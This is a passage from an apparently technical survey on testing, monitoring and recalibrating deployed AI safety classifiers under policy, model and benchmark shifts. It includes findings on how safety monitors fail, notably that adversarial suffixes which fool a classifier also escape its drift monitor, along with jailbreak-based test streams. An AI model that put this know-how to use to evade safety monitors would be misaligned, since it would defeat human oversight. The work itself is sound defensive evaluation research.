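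## Experiments that tell the three changes apart

In most published comparisons of safety classifiers, the policy, the responses and the prompts all differ at once, so a difference in results has several possible explanations. An experimenter can separate their effects by changing one and holding the other two fixed.

### Changing one thing at a time

| Change to test | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed |
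|---|---|---|
| Policy | The guideline that annotators apply | Prompts and responses |
| Response source | The model that answers | Prompts, guideline and annotators |
| Benchmark | The prompts | Answering models, guideline and annotators |

To test a policy change, annotators label the same pairs of prompt and response under both the old and new policies. A classifier that doesn't read the policy needs only one run, while one that does needs a run with each policy text. Its verdicts under the new text show how well it adapts. Comparing its verdicts under the old text with the new labels shows how much less accurate it is if nobody updates the text.

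Piao and colleagues used this design for images. For AI agents, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses an existing set of 1,476 records of agents' actions, each with a strict and a lenient human label. *PolicyShiftGuard* relabels images with a program that applies each policy's rule to recorded facts about the image. A new policy needs no new human labels, provided the recorded facts cover everything it mentions. The three vision models that recorded the facts agreed on 97.5% of them, but they can all make the same mistake, so people need to check a sample.

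To test a change of response source, the experimenter gives both models the same prompts and system instructions, and annotators label all the answers under one policy. This is harder with long conversations, because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so changing the model also changes the later prompts. The experimenter can instead give both models the same conversation up to the last reply, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

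She et al. show why experimenters need to take care when holding parts of the setup fixed. They tested how the number of documents added to a query affects a guard model's verdict on a response. Generating new responses for each number of documents would have changed the response as well, so they kept the responses written with five documents and varied only the number of documents given to the guard model. One document was enough to flip many verdicts, and going from one to eight raised the flip rate of the least stable guard model only from 12.4% to 15.5%.

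To test a change of benchmark, the experimenter changes the prompts but has the same models answer both sets and the same annotators label the answers under the same guideline. Any filter, such as discarding items on which annotators disagree, must also apply to both sets. This isolates the effect of the prompts. If accuracy falls further on the new benchmark's published responses and labels, the extra loss comes from its responses, its labels or its filter. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because it also changes the training data.

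### Matching prevalence and checking the labels

A new source or prompt set often changes the share of unsafe responses, which can alter accuracy even if the classifier is just as good at recognizing each kind of response. To remove this effect, the experimenter measures the share of unsafe responses caught and the share of safe ones passed for each source and prompt set, then combines the two rates assuming the same share of unsafe responses throughout. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead kept equal numbers of unsafe and safe responses. This also removes the effect, but it discards labeled responses and can leave each source with different prompts. The unadjusted figures are still worth reporting, because an operator who switches models will have to deal with any extra unsafe responses.

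Annotators should not know which model wrote a response, since they may judge a model with a good reputation more leniently. The experimenter can shuffle the responses and remove any model names. Style may still reveal the source, so the experimenter can ask annotators afterwards to guess it and check whether they beat chance. Annotators have to know the policy to apply it, but assigning them to policies at random makes it unlikely that the strictest ones all get the same policy. No annotator should see the classifier's output before labelling.

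Labelling errors limit how accurate a classifier can appear. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the classifier's, a classifier with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = A - e\,(2A - 1)$$

Suppose a new policy is vaguer than the old one, so annotators mislabel 9% of items instead of 4%. The measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 92% of the time under both policies would fall from 88.6% to 84.4%, and that of a perfect classifier would fall from 96% to 91%. The experimenter can detect the increase in labeling errors by having two people label some items independently. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 92.3% of items under the old policy but 83.6% under the new one.

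This ceiling must be estimated separately for each policy, source and prompt set. Measuring agreement also doesn't reveal errors that annotators share, such as misreading the same clause. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes two further checks. Hired annotators had to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. With only 90 labels, the true rate could be four or five points lower.

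### A reworded policy as a control

If a classifier takes the policy as input, its verdicts may change because of the new wording instead of the new rules. Testing it on a reworded policy with the same meaning controls for this. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and how much risk the policy tolerates. A rewrite passed only if all three found no difference on any point, and 97% passed at the first attempt.

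The researchers also ran each judge three times on the identical prompt, because language models can change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. They subtracted the rate of flips across these repeated runs from the rate of flips after rewording.

| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Extra flips after rewording | Flips after a real change, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
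| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the reruns, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked about as sensitive to wording as Gemini, although nearly all its flips were noise. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy caused the most extra flips, up to 9.1%. The real policy change had a much larger effect, and all but one of its flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The figures suggest that judges respond strongly to real changes, but that wording adds an error of several percentage points, which an experimenter could mistake for part of the policy's effect. This reading is milder than the researchers' conclusion that judges can't tell a real change from a cosmetic one.

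The experiment also needs a rule for counting missing verdicts. After rewording, 153 of Gemini's answers were not in a readable format. Leaving them out gives the 7.6% flip rate in the table, but counting them as flips raises it to 26.6%.

### Two policies, two sources, two prompt sets

One-factor tests don't show what happens when the changes coincide. For that, the experimenter needs all eight combinations of old and new policy, source and prompts. With 500 prompts in each set, the work is as follows:

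- Both models answer all 1,000 prompts, which gives 2,000 responses.
- Annotators label each response under both policies, which takes 4,000 labels, plus 400 if a second person labels a tenth of them.
- The classifier scores the 2,000 responses once, or twice if it reads the policy. The reworded control adds another 2,000 runs but no labels.

The table gives invented accuracies for a classifier that doesn't read the policy. Prevalence is equal in all eight rows because we assume that the four groups of responses start with the same share of unsafe ones, and that the new policy bans as many exchanges as it newly permits.

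| Policy | Source | Prompts | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 90 | 0 |
| New | Old | Old | 82 | 8 |
| Old | New | Old | 84 | 6 |
| Old | Old | New | 80 | 10 |
| New | New | Old | 78 | 12 |
| New | Old | New | 74 | 16 |
| Old | New | New | 71 | 19 |
| New | New | New | 66 | 24 |

### Why the order matters

An analyst can introduce the changes one at a time and record how much accuracy falls at each step, but how much of the 24-point loss is attributed to each change depends on the order in which they are introduced.

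| Order of changes | Policy | Source | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, source, prompts | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Policy, prompts, source | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Source, policy, prompts | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Source, prompts, policy | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Prompts, policy, source | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prompts, source, policy | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |

The source accounts for 4 to 9 points depending on the row, so a team could cite the top row to defend its choice of model or the row above the average to attack it. Standard statistical software can hide a similar choice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which divides up the variation in how quickly monitors detect a shift, notes that the main factors' shares depend on the order of the terms when some combinations have more data than others.

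The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, applied it to distribution shift by treating each change as a player and the resulting change in performance as the earnings. If v(C) is the loss when only the changes in group C have happened, and there are n changes in all, the share of change i is

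$$\text{share}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{C \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The policy change can be added to four groups C of the other changes: neither, source alone, prompts alone, and both. The additional losses are 8, 6, 6 and 5, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the policy's share is their weighted average, 6.3. The three shares always add up to the total loss, and a change that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero. The number of combinations doubles with each extra change, so ten changes would need 1,024 cells.

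Shapley shares suit a report on what went wrong, because they average over every order in which the three changes could have been made. They are less suitable for choosing a repair, which might reverse one change while the other two stay in place. An operator now at 66% would gain 8 points by bringing back the old source, rather than its Shapley share of 6.8, and 5 points by bringing back the old policy, rather than 6.3.

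### Interactions

Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The new policy alone lowers the score by 8 points and the new source alone lowers it by 6, but together they lower it by 12, so their interaction is −2. The interaction is also −2 for policy and prompts, and it is +3 for source and prompts. One further point of loss appears only when all three changes occur together.

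The separate losses of 8, 6 and 10 happen to add up to 24, the same as the loss from all three changes together. An analyst who ran only the one-factor tests and the final combination would therefore miss the four interactions, which cancel out.

The interactions are negative because the policy change lowers accuracy less when the classifier already makes more mistakes on the exchanges whose labels flip. As shown earlier, a policy that flips a share φ of the labels lowers accuracy by φ(2a − 1), where a is the classifier's accuracy on those exchanges before the policy change. If φ is 10% throughout, the loss of 8 points corresponds to an a of 90%. After a change of source or prompts, the loss of 6 points corresponds to 80%, and after both, the loss of 5 points corresponds to 75%.

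A positive interaction between source and prompts could arise if the new model refuses blunt requests as the old one did, but partly complies with the disguised requests in the new set. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found interactions in real data, as did She and colleagues.

### How certain the shares are

Each prompt supplies four results, because two models answer it and annotators label each answer under two policies. A hard prompt tends to cause several errors at once, so the four results are not independent. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, should therefore draw whole prompts:

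1. Draw 500 prompts from each set at random, with replacement, and keep all four results for each.
2. Recompute the eight accuracies, the shares and the interactions.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Drawing the results separately would usually make the interval too narrow for the prompts' effect and too wide for the source's effect. If several prompts are versions of one request, the experimenter should draw requests rather than prompts.

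With 500 prompts per set, the 6.3 points attributed to the policy would be uncertain by about two points at most. The 10.8 points attributed to the prompts would be uncertain by roughly three to five points, because the two sets share no prompts and so can't be compared prompt by prompt.

Detecting interactions takes far more data. Suppose that for 20% of prompts, switching models changes whether the verdict is right. The 3-point interaction between source and prompts would then have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,400 prompts in each set.

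Splitting the results by category also requires many examples. Priye and colleagues calculated how many it takes to certify, with an 80% chance of success per group, that precision is at least 90% in each of fifty groups. Each group needs 450 examples if the true error rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%, just inside the 10% limit.

### Signs in ordinary data

Operators often notice a problem before anyone has run an experiment. Some patterns in ordinary data suggest a cause, but each has exceptions.

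| Sign | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC is stable but calibration is worse | Prevalence changed |
| Correcting for the new prevalence restores calibration | Prevalence changed |
| Relabelling under the old policy restores accuracy | Policy changed |
| Inputs look the same but errors increase | Policy changed |

AUROC can also stay the same after a policy change. Suppose a classifier ranks content perfectly by severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the company raises the minimum level for unsafe content from 3 to 4. AUROC is 1 under both policies, but at the old threshold the classifier now wrongly blocks all level 3 content. A new source that raises every score by the same small amount also leaves AUROC unchanged.

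Recovery after prior correction is stronger evidence if the operator uses a measured prevalence instead of whatever value fits best. For example, the earlier classifier gave 200 exchanges a score of 0.9 and 800 a score of 0.1. If a new policy permits about 16 of the unsafe exchanges at the high score and 38 at the low one, the odds of harm halve at both scores, so an operator who tries different corrections will find one that repairs the scores completely. But the measured prevalence falls only from 26% to 20.6%, which would justify multiplying the odds by 0.74, not 0.5. The mismatch shows that something other than prevalence has changed.

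*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) turns the prevalence check into a procedure that needs no new labels. The procedure estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's scores, resamples the old data to match, and tests whether the old and new data still differ. If they don't, it attributes the shift to prevalence. It compares the images' features as well as the scores, because tests on scores miss many shifts. With 250 mammography exams from a different mix of scanners, a test on scores detected 25% of the shifts, while nearly all the tests on features detected at least 80%. The procedure cannot identify concept shift, so it would report a pure policy change as no shift.

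Relabelling is the most direct test for a change of policy. In the crossed example, relabelling the final data under the old policy would raise accuracy from 66% to 71%. But new annotators may correct old mistakes, which would raise accuracy even if the policy had not changed. The same annotators should therefore label the sample under both policies.

More errors on inputs that appear unchanged can have more mundane causes. The team may have started to count errors among appealed cases instead of in a random sample, or hired stricter reviewers. Engineers may have changed the classifier's prompt template. Rerunning the classifier on archived exchanges would reveal a changed template, because the scores would differ from those on file. The inputs may also have changed in a way that the monitoring doesn't measure.

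### Why unlabelled data can't reveal a policy shift

A classifier that never sees the policy could operate in either of two worlds. In world 1, a company still bans ordinary campaign speeches, while in world 2 it has just permitted them. Users send the same messages in both.

| Exchange | Share of traffic | Score | Correct label, world 1 | Correct label, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with homework | 70% | 0.1 | Safe | Safe |
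| Instructions for a bomb | 20% | 0.9 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Ordinary campaign speech | 10% | 0.9 | Unsafe | Safe |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is right 100% of the time in world 1 and 90% of the time in world 2. A monitoring method that receives only the exchanges and their scores gets the same data in both worlds, so it must produce the same accuracy estimate in both. If it estimates 95%, it is off by five percentage points in both worlds, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them. More traffic wouldn't help, and neither would labels from before the change, because both would be the same in the two worlds.

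Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without further assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if the data and an assumption about the shift together determine the new P(y | x). Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data.

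Their own method finds a confidence threshold such that the share of old items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those items. It then predicts that accuracy on new data equals the share of new items above the same threshold. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the assumption fails after a policy change that leaves the inputs the same. The share above the threshold doesn't change, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

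Other work finds the same limit. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of old labelled and new unlabelled data can identify the right features, because the two datasets differ only in their labelling. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that even a method that can output a set of possible labels needs some restriction on how P(Y | X) can change to be both reliable and useful for every class. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that detectors that work without labels assume that inputs and labels usually change together.

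A company that has rewritten its policy knows it has done so. The dangerous changes are the ones it doesn't notice, such as when reviewers gradually read a clause more strictly. Even then, a few labels can be enough to reveal the change. In the example, a random sample of 29 exchanges has a 95% chance of including at least one campaign speech, and one correct label on that speech would tell the two worlds apart.

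### Decomposing data that already exist

Sometimes an operator has labelled data from before and after a change but can't run a new experiment. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the increase in errors between changed inputs and changed labels. Let P be the old data and Q the new, and let R_P(X) and R_Q(X) be the classifier's error rates on input X in each. The two error rates can be compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so the method defines a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both. The increase in errors is then

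$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed labels}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

To estimate S, the analyst trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal amounts of old and new data, the analyst then weights each old item by its estimated probability of being new, and each new item by its estimated probability of being old. Items that could plausibly come from either dataset therefore count the most.

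In one of their tests, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels, but the drop occurred because the researchers had withheld people's education, which differs between the states. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The diagnosis was useful, but a similar omission could mislead an analyst studying moderation. If the features used to summarise responses omit an important detail, such as whether a recipe gives quantities, a change in that detail will look like a change of policy.

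A related method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for the subgroups where a model's performance drops most. A classifier of toxic comments was 1.3% less accurate on comments that mention women than on the rest. The test gave strong evidence that different inputs were responsible (p = 0.00) and no evidence that the labels followed a different rule (p = 0.83). The affected comments tended to discuss politics, race and identity. The high p-value doesn't prove that the labelling was the same, since the test could have missed a small difference.

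Zhang and colleagues' Shapley method can also work from existing data, by reweighting the old data to estimate each missing combination. It can separate more than two changes, but the analyst must know which variables influence which. This is fairly clear in content moderation, where the prompt and the source produce the response, and the prompt, response and policy determine the label.

One case study moved a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the Midwest to hospitals in the South, after removing many older patients from the Midwestern data. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss to age. Collecting more data on older patients and retraining then reduced the loss by 36.6%.

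Reweighting works only if the old and new data overlap, and text from different models or benchmarks often doesn't. Fomin's classifier, for instance, nearly always identified the dataset a prompt came from. Suppose that, of 1,000 new exchanges, 980 have a 0.1% estimated probability of coming from the old data and the other 20 have a 50% probability. Those 20 exchanges would carry 91% of the total weight, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 24 exchanges. The 20 might also be unusual, such as one-line refusals that any model could write.

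Zhang and colleagues' method needs even more overlap than Cai and colleagues'. It requires that everything that can occur in the new data was also possible in the old data. If the new model writes out its reasoning and the old one never did, reweighting the old responses cannot show how the classifier handles reasoning.

Cai and colleagues allow the analyst to compare other variables instead of the full input. If both models answered the same prompts, the analyst can compare the prompts alone, which overlap completely. But the remaining term then combines the effects of source and policy, and separating them requires a sample labelled under both policies. A pure policy change is the easiest case, because all the inputs overlap and relabelling gives the answer without weights.

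### A design for a small budget

Suppose an operator can afford 600 labels. With 100 prompts in each set and both models answering, there are 400 responses to label:

- Annotators label all 400 under the old policy.
- A keyword search or a language model picks out the responses that the changed clauses might affect, say 80, and annotators label those under the new policy.
- Annotators also label 40 of the other 320 under the new policy, chosen at random, to check what the search missed.
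- The last 80 labels are second opinions, to estimate disagreement.

All other responses keep their old labels. Even if none of the 40 randomly checked labels changes, up to 7% of the other 320 responses could still need new labels, so the operator should search broadly for responses that may need relabeling.

This covers all eight combinations but can detect only large effects. Under the same assumptions as before, the margin of error for the average effect is about three to four points for the policy (if the search misses nothing), about six for the source, and eight to eleven for the prompts. An operator who mainly suspects the prompts should use more of them. Giving each prompt to only one of the two models, chosen at random, allows 200 prompts per set for the same number of labels. The margin for the prompts is then about eight points, but the margin for the source rises to nearly eight.

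Some controls need hardly any labels. When the same item goes through a classifier twice, with a reworded policy or a new prompt template, its correct label stays the same. Only the items whose verdict flips can affect accuracy, so annotators need to label only a sample of those:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{flip rate} \times (\text{share corrected} - \text{share broken})$$

She and colleagues used this shortcut, labelling only a sample of flips. It doesn't work for a new policy or a new source, because the correct labels may change even where the verdict stays the same.

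## Monitoring a deployed classifier and repairing its scores

An operator can find out what has changed by relabelling, but relabelling doesn't correct the scores. The easiest repairs leave the classifier unchanged and apply a formula to its scores.

### Three formulas for adjusting a score

The formulas are easiest to compare when written as log-odds, ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the unsafe score. For a guard model that answers with one of two tokens, ℓ is the difference between their logits.

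Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed, divides the log-odds by a number T:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell/T}}$$

Logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.6 for "safe" give a score of 0.80, and a T of 2 lowers it to 0.67. A T above 1 moves every score towards one half. No score crosses one half, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The operator needs a labelled validation set and picks the T that makes its n labels most likely:

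$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting unsafe score b as the model's bias. Every score's odds are then divided by the odds of b:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \Big/ \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The correction divides a classifier's odds of "unsafe" by the odds it gives a blank prompt. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt an unsafe score of 0.245, so the correction multiplies its odds by 3.1 and raises a score of 0.4 to 0.67. Aegis Defensive gives a blank prompt 0.706, so the correction lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.38. Both changes reverse the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do.

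Batch calibration uses the same formula, but b is the average score over a batch of unlabelled exchanges. An exchange with an average score therefore ends up at 0.5, whatever the average was. Prior correction also multiplies all odds by the same number, but that number comes from the old and new prevalence.

### Results on nine guard models

Liu and colleagues tried all three methods. The table gives the average ECE in percent over seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses. MD-Judge and HarmBench's two classifiers classify only responses.

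| Guard model | Prompts: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Responses: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
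| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

On prompts, contextual calibration reduced error for five of the six guard models by less than three points each, but raised WildGuard's by almost ten. On responses, temperature scaling reduced error for eight of the nine models by up to 3.3 points, while contextual calibration increased it for seven. Every method increased MD-Judge's error. No guard model's average error fell below 11%, so these methods offer modest improvements at best.

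A guard model's output on a blank input is a poor estimate of its bias on long exchanges. With both prompt and response blank, Llama Guard 3 gives "safe" a probability of 98.8%. Correcting for this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 82, which turns a score of 0.02 into 0.63. Batch calibration fails because it pulls scores towards one half even when most of them should be high. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, and the method raised WildGuard's expected calibration error there from 4.4% to 25.2%.

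The temperature results depend on the data used to choose T. Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest and applied it to every dataset, since most had no validation set. XSTest is also one of the seven prompt sets in the average, and without it temperature scaling improves Llama Guard's average by 0.7 points instead of 2.2. On WildGuard's responses, the temperature chosen on XSTest's 450 labels raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, but one chosen on 100 labels from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 8.6%.

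Scaling with a single temperature also doesn't remove the differences in calibration error between response sources. Llama Guard's ECE across the ten response models ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% before scaling and from 8.9% to 46.9% after it.

### Which change each formula can repair

The table applies the formulas to the earlier example of 1,000 exchanges that score either 0.9 or 0.1. It gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the score and the true share of unsafe exchanges. The results show what the formulas can do in principle, since they assume that the operator chooses T with labels from the new data and knows the new prevalence exactly.

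| What changed | No repair | Temperature | Batch | Prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Policy | 6.0 | 9.6 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Response source | 5.0 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Prevalence only | 11.2 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 0 |

Temperature scaling nearly removes the calibration error caused by the change of source, because the classifier is about equally overconfident in both verdicts. After the policy change, only the high score is wrong. The best temperature moves the scores to 0.84 and 0.16, but the true shares are 60% and 10%. Standard ECE still falls from 6% to zero, because every verdict now has a confidence of 84% and 84% of all verdicts are right. An operator who checked only ECE would therefore miss the errors in both scores.

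Batch calibration makes scores worse even when nothing has changed, because it effectively assumes that half of the traffic is unsafe. It also adjusts scores in the wrong direction when harm becomes more common, because the average score rises and the method then lowers the score of any given exchange. Contextual calibration isn't in the table because its constant comes from a blank input and doesn't depend on the traffic. It can reduce a guard model's constant bias towards one label, but it can't adjust to a new source or benchmark. It could adjust to a new policy only if the guard model takes the policy as input.

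Platt scaling would repair all four rows, because it fits both a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, and two parameters are enough to correct two scores. But if the classifier gave newly permitted campaign speeches the same score as bomb-making instructions, they would still share a score after Platt scaling. After the policy change, AUROC would stay at 0.75 and accuracy at 84%. Recalibration can correct the probabilities, but fixing the verdicts takes more information than the score contains.

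Recalibration can go wrong if careful annotators disagree about the labels. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures chosen using single labels with temperatures chosen using the full spread of annotators' votes. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the temperatures based on the full spread were two to three and a half times higher. The two temperatures came from different sets of items, which may explain part of the gap, and the models were small language models rather than guard models. But the result suggests that an operator with a vague policy should collect several labels per item and keep the disagreements.

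A validation set can also differ from deployment in format. Pham and colleagues compared calibration methods on their three benchmarks of agent records and custom policies, where their guard model's ECE averaged 30.0% without calibration. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.5%, contextual calibration to 15.3%, and Thermometer, which trains a small network to predict the temperature, to 10.3%. The training penalty on misplaced confidence, described earlier, gave a lower ECE, 7.9%, but requires retraining the model.

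### Watching the scores

Operators also need to know when a repair is due. Leong tests a monitor that needs no labels in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. It keeps a window of the most recent scores and compares them with a fixed reference sample. For each value x, let F_window(x) and F_ref(x) be the shares of scores at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between them:

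$$D = \max_x \,\bigl|F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

The monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

In the example with two scores, D is 0.16 after the rise in prevalence, 0.05 after the change of source and zero after the policy change. With 100 scores in the window and 100 in the reference, chance alone produces differences of around 0.05, so this monitor would usually miss the change of source. Detecting it reliably would take about 900 exchanges before the change and 900 after it.

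Leong's main experiment crossed four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, which makes 800 cells. Two of the classifiers were small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the others were Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish
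- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- public jailbreak prompts
- prompts with adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

An alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a parallel stream without a shift. The monitor met this standard in 86.8% of cells. In the other 106 cells, it raised the alarm too early or also raised one on the parallel stream, but it never missed a shift completely. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. For Llama Guard 3, the delay averaged over both window sizes ranged from 28 prompts for adversarial suffixes to 94 for Singlish.

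These streams had a uniform background, which live traffic rarely has. When Leong tested the DeBERTa monitor on harmless traffic that mixed general chat, code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. An operator should therefore take the reference from its own traffic rather than from a benchmark.

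In the main experiment, all the traffic also changed at once. In a simulation where only some of it changed, the KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once the new material made up 20% of prompts. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not find out why.

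### An alarm is not a loss of accuracy

The 86.8% doesn't measure how often the monitor would detect a failing classifier. The reference prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a perfect classifier would score the reference prompts near 0 and most of the shifted ones near 1. D would approach 1 and the alarm would sound, even though the classifier's accuracy was still 100%. A classifier that missed every harmful prompt and scored all the shifted prompts near 0 would cause no alarm.

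A smaller experiment came close to the second case. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and ran them through all four classifiers. DeBERTa's monitor raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3, which the suffixes were not designed to fool, scored most of the same prompts as unsafe, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40. The set is very small, but it shows that an attack can escape a classifier's monitor because it fools the classifier.

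Harmless text can also set off the alarm. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still detected the shift in the long texts, but it was mostly reacting to the harmless text around the harmful passages.

A test of whether drift alarms track lost accuracy would keep the share of harmful prompts constant, change only their style or source, and compare the alarms with the measured fall in accuracy. *DriftGuard* moves toward this by adding signals for harm-related features and model risk to its test for general drift.

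### Reweighting old labels

After an alarm, Leong's system uses weighted conformal prediction to try to reuse old labels for new traffic. Ordinary conformal prediction computes α for each labelled calibration item, where α is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. It then finds a cut-off q so that about 90% of these items have an α of at most q. For a new item, it outputs every label whose α would be at most q. If q is 0.3, a score of 0.8 yields only "unsafe". A score of 0.5 yields no label if q is 0.3 and both labels if q is 0.6, and the item goes to a reviewer in either case.

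The correct label is among the outputs at least 90% of the time, provided that the old and new items come from the same distribution. After a covariate shift they don't, so the weighted version counts each old item in proportion to how typical it is of the new traffic:

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}, \qquad q = \min\Bigl\{t : \frac{\sum_{i:\,\alpha_i \le t} w_i}{\sum_j w_j + 1} \ge 0.9\Bigr\}$$

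Leong estimated these density ratios by training a simple classifier on the guard models' internal representations to tell old items from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. This failed for every guard model except DeBERTa, three of the four. Each representation had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred texts, so the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It treated every old item as almost impossible in the new traffic, and all the weights fell to 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they carried no information about the shift, and the cut-off hardly moved.

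The share of Llama Guard 3's outputs that included the correct label fell from 89% before the shift to 17.5% on paraphrased prompts. Weighting raised it only to 19%. For DeBERTa, where the weights did not collapse, weighting raised the share from 39.5% to 78.5%.

In a control experiment, Leong split Text-Moderation's harmless texts at random, so there was no shift to find. The simple classifier still classified its training examples with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones, which suggests that too many dimensions caused much of the separation. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised Llama Guard 3's coverage (the share of outputs that include the correct label) on public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. The weights collapsed again with 128 dimensions.

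Even these recoveries are hard to interpret. The calibration items were all safe and the new ones all unsafe, and no weighting of safe examples can show how a classifier scores unsafe ones. Outputs with both labels also count towards coverage, because they always include the correct one, and Leong didn't count them. If most outputs had both labels, reviewers would have to read most of the traffic, and 90% coverage would be of little use.

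### Correcting individual verdicts

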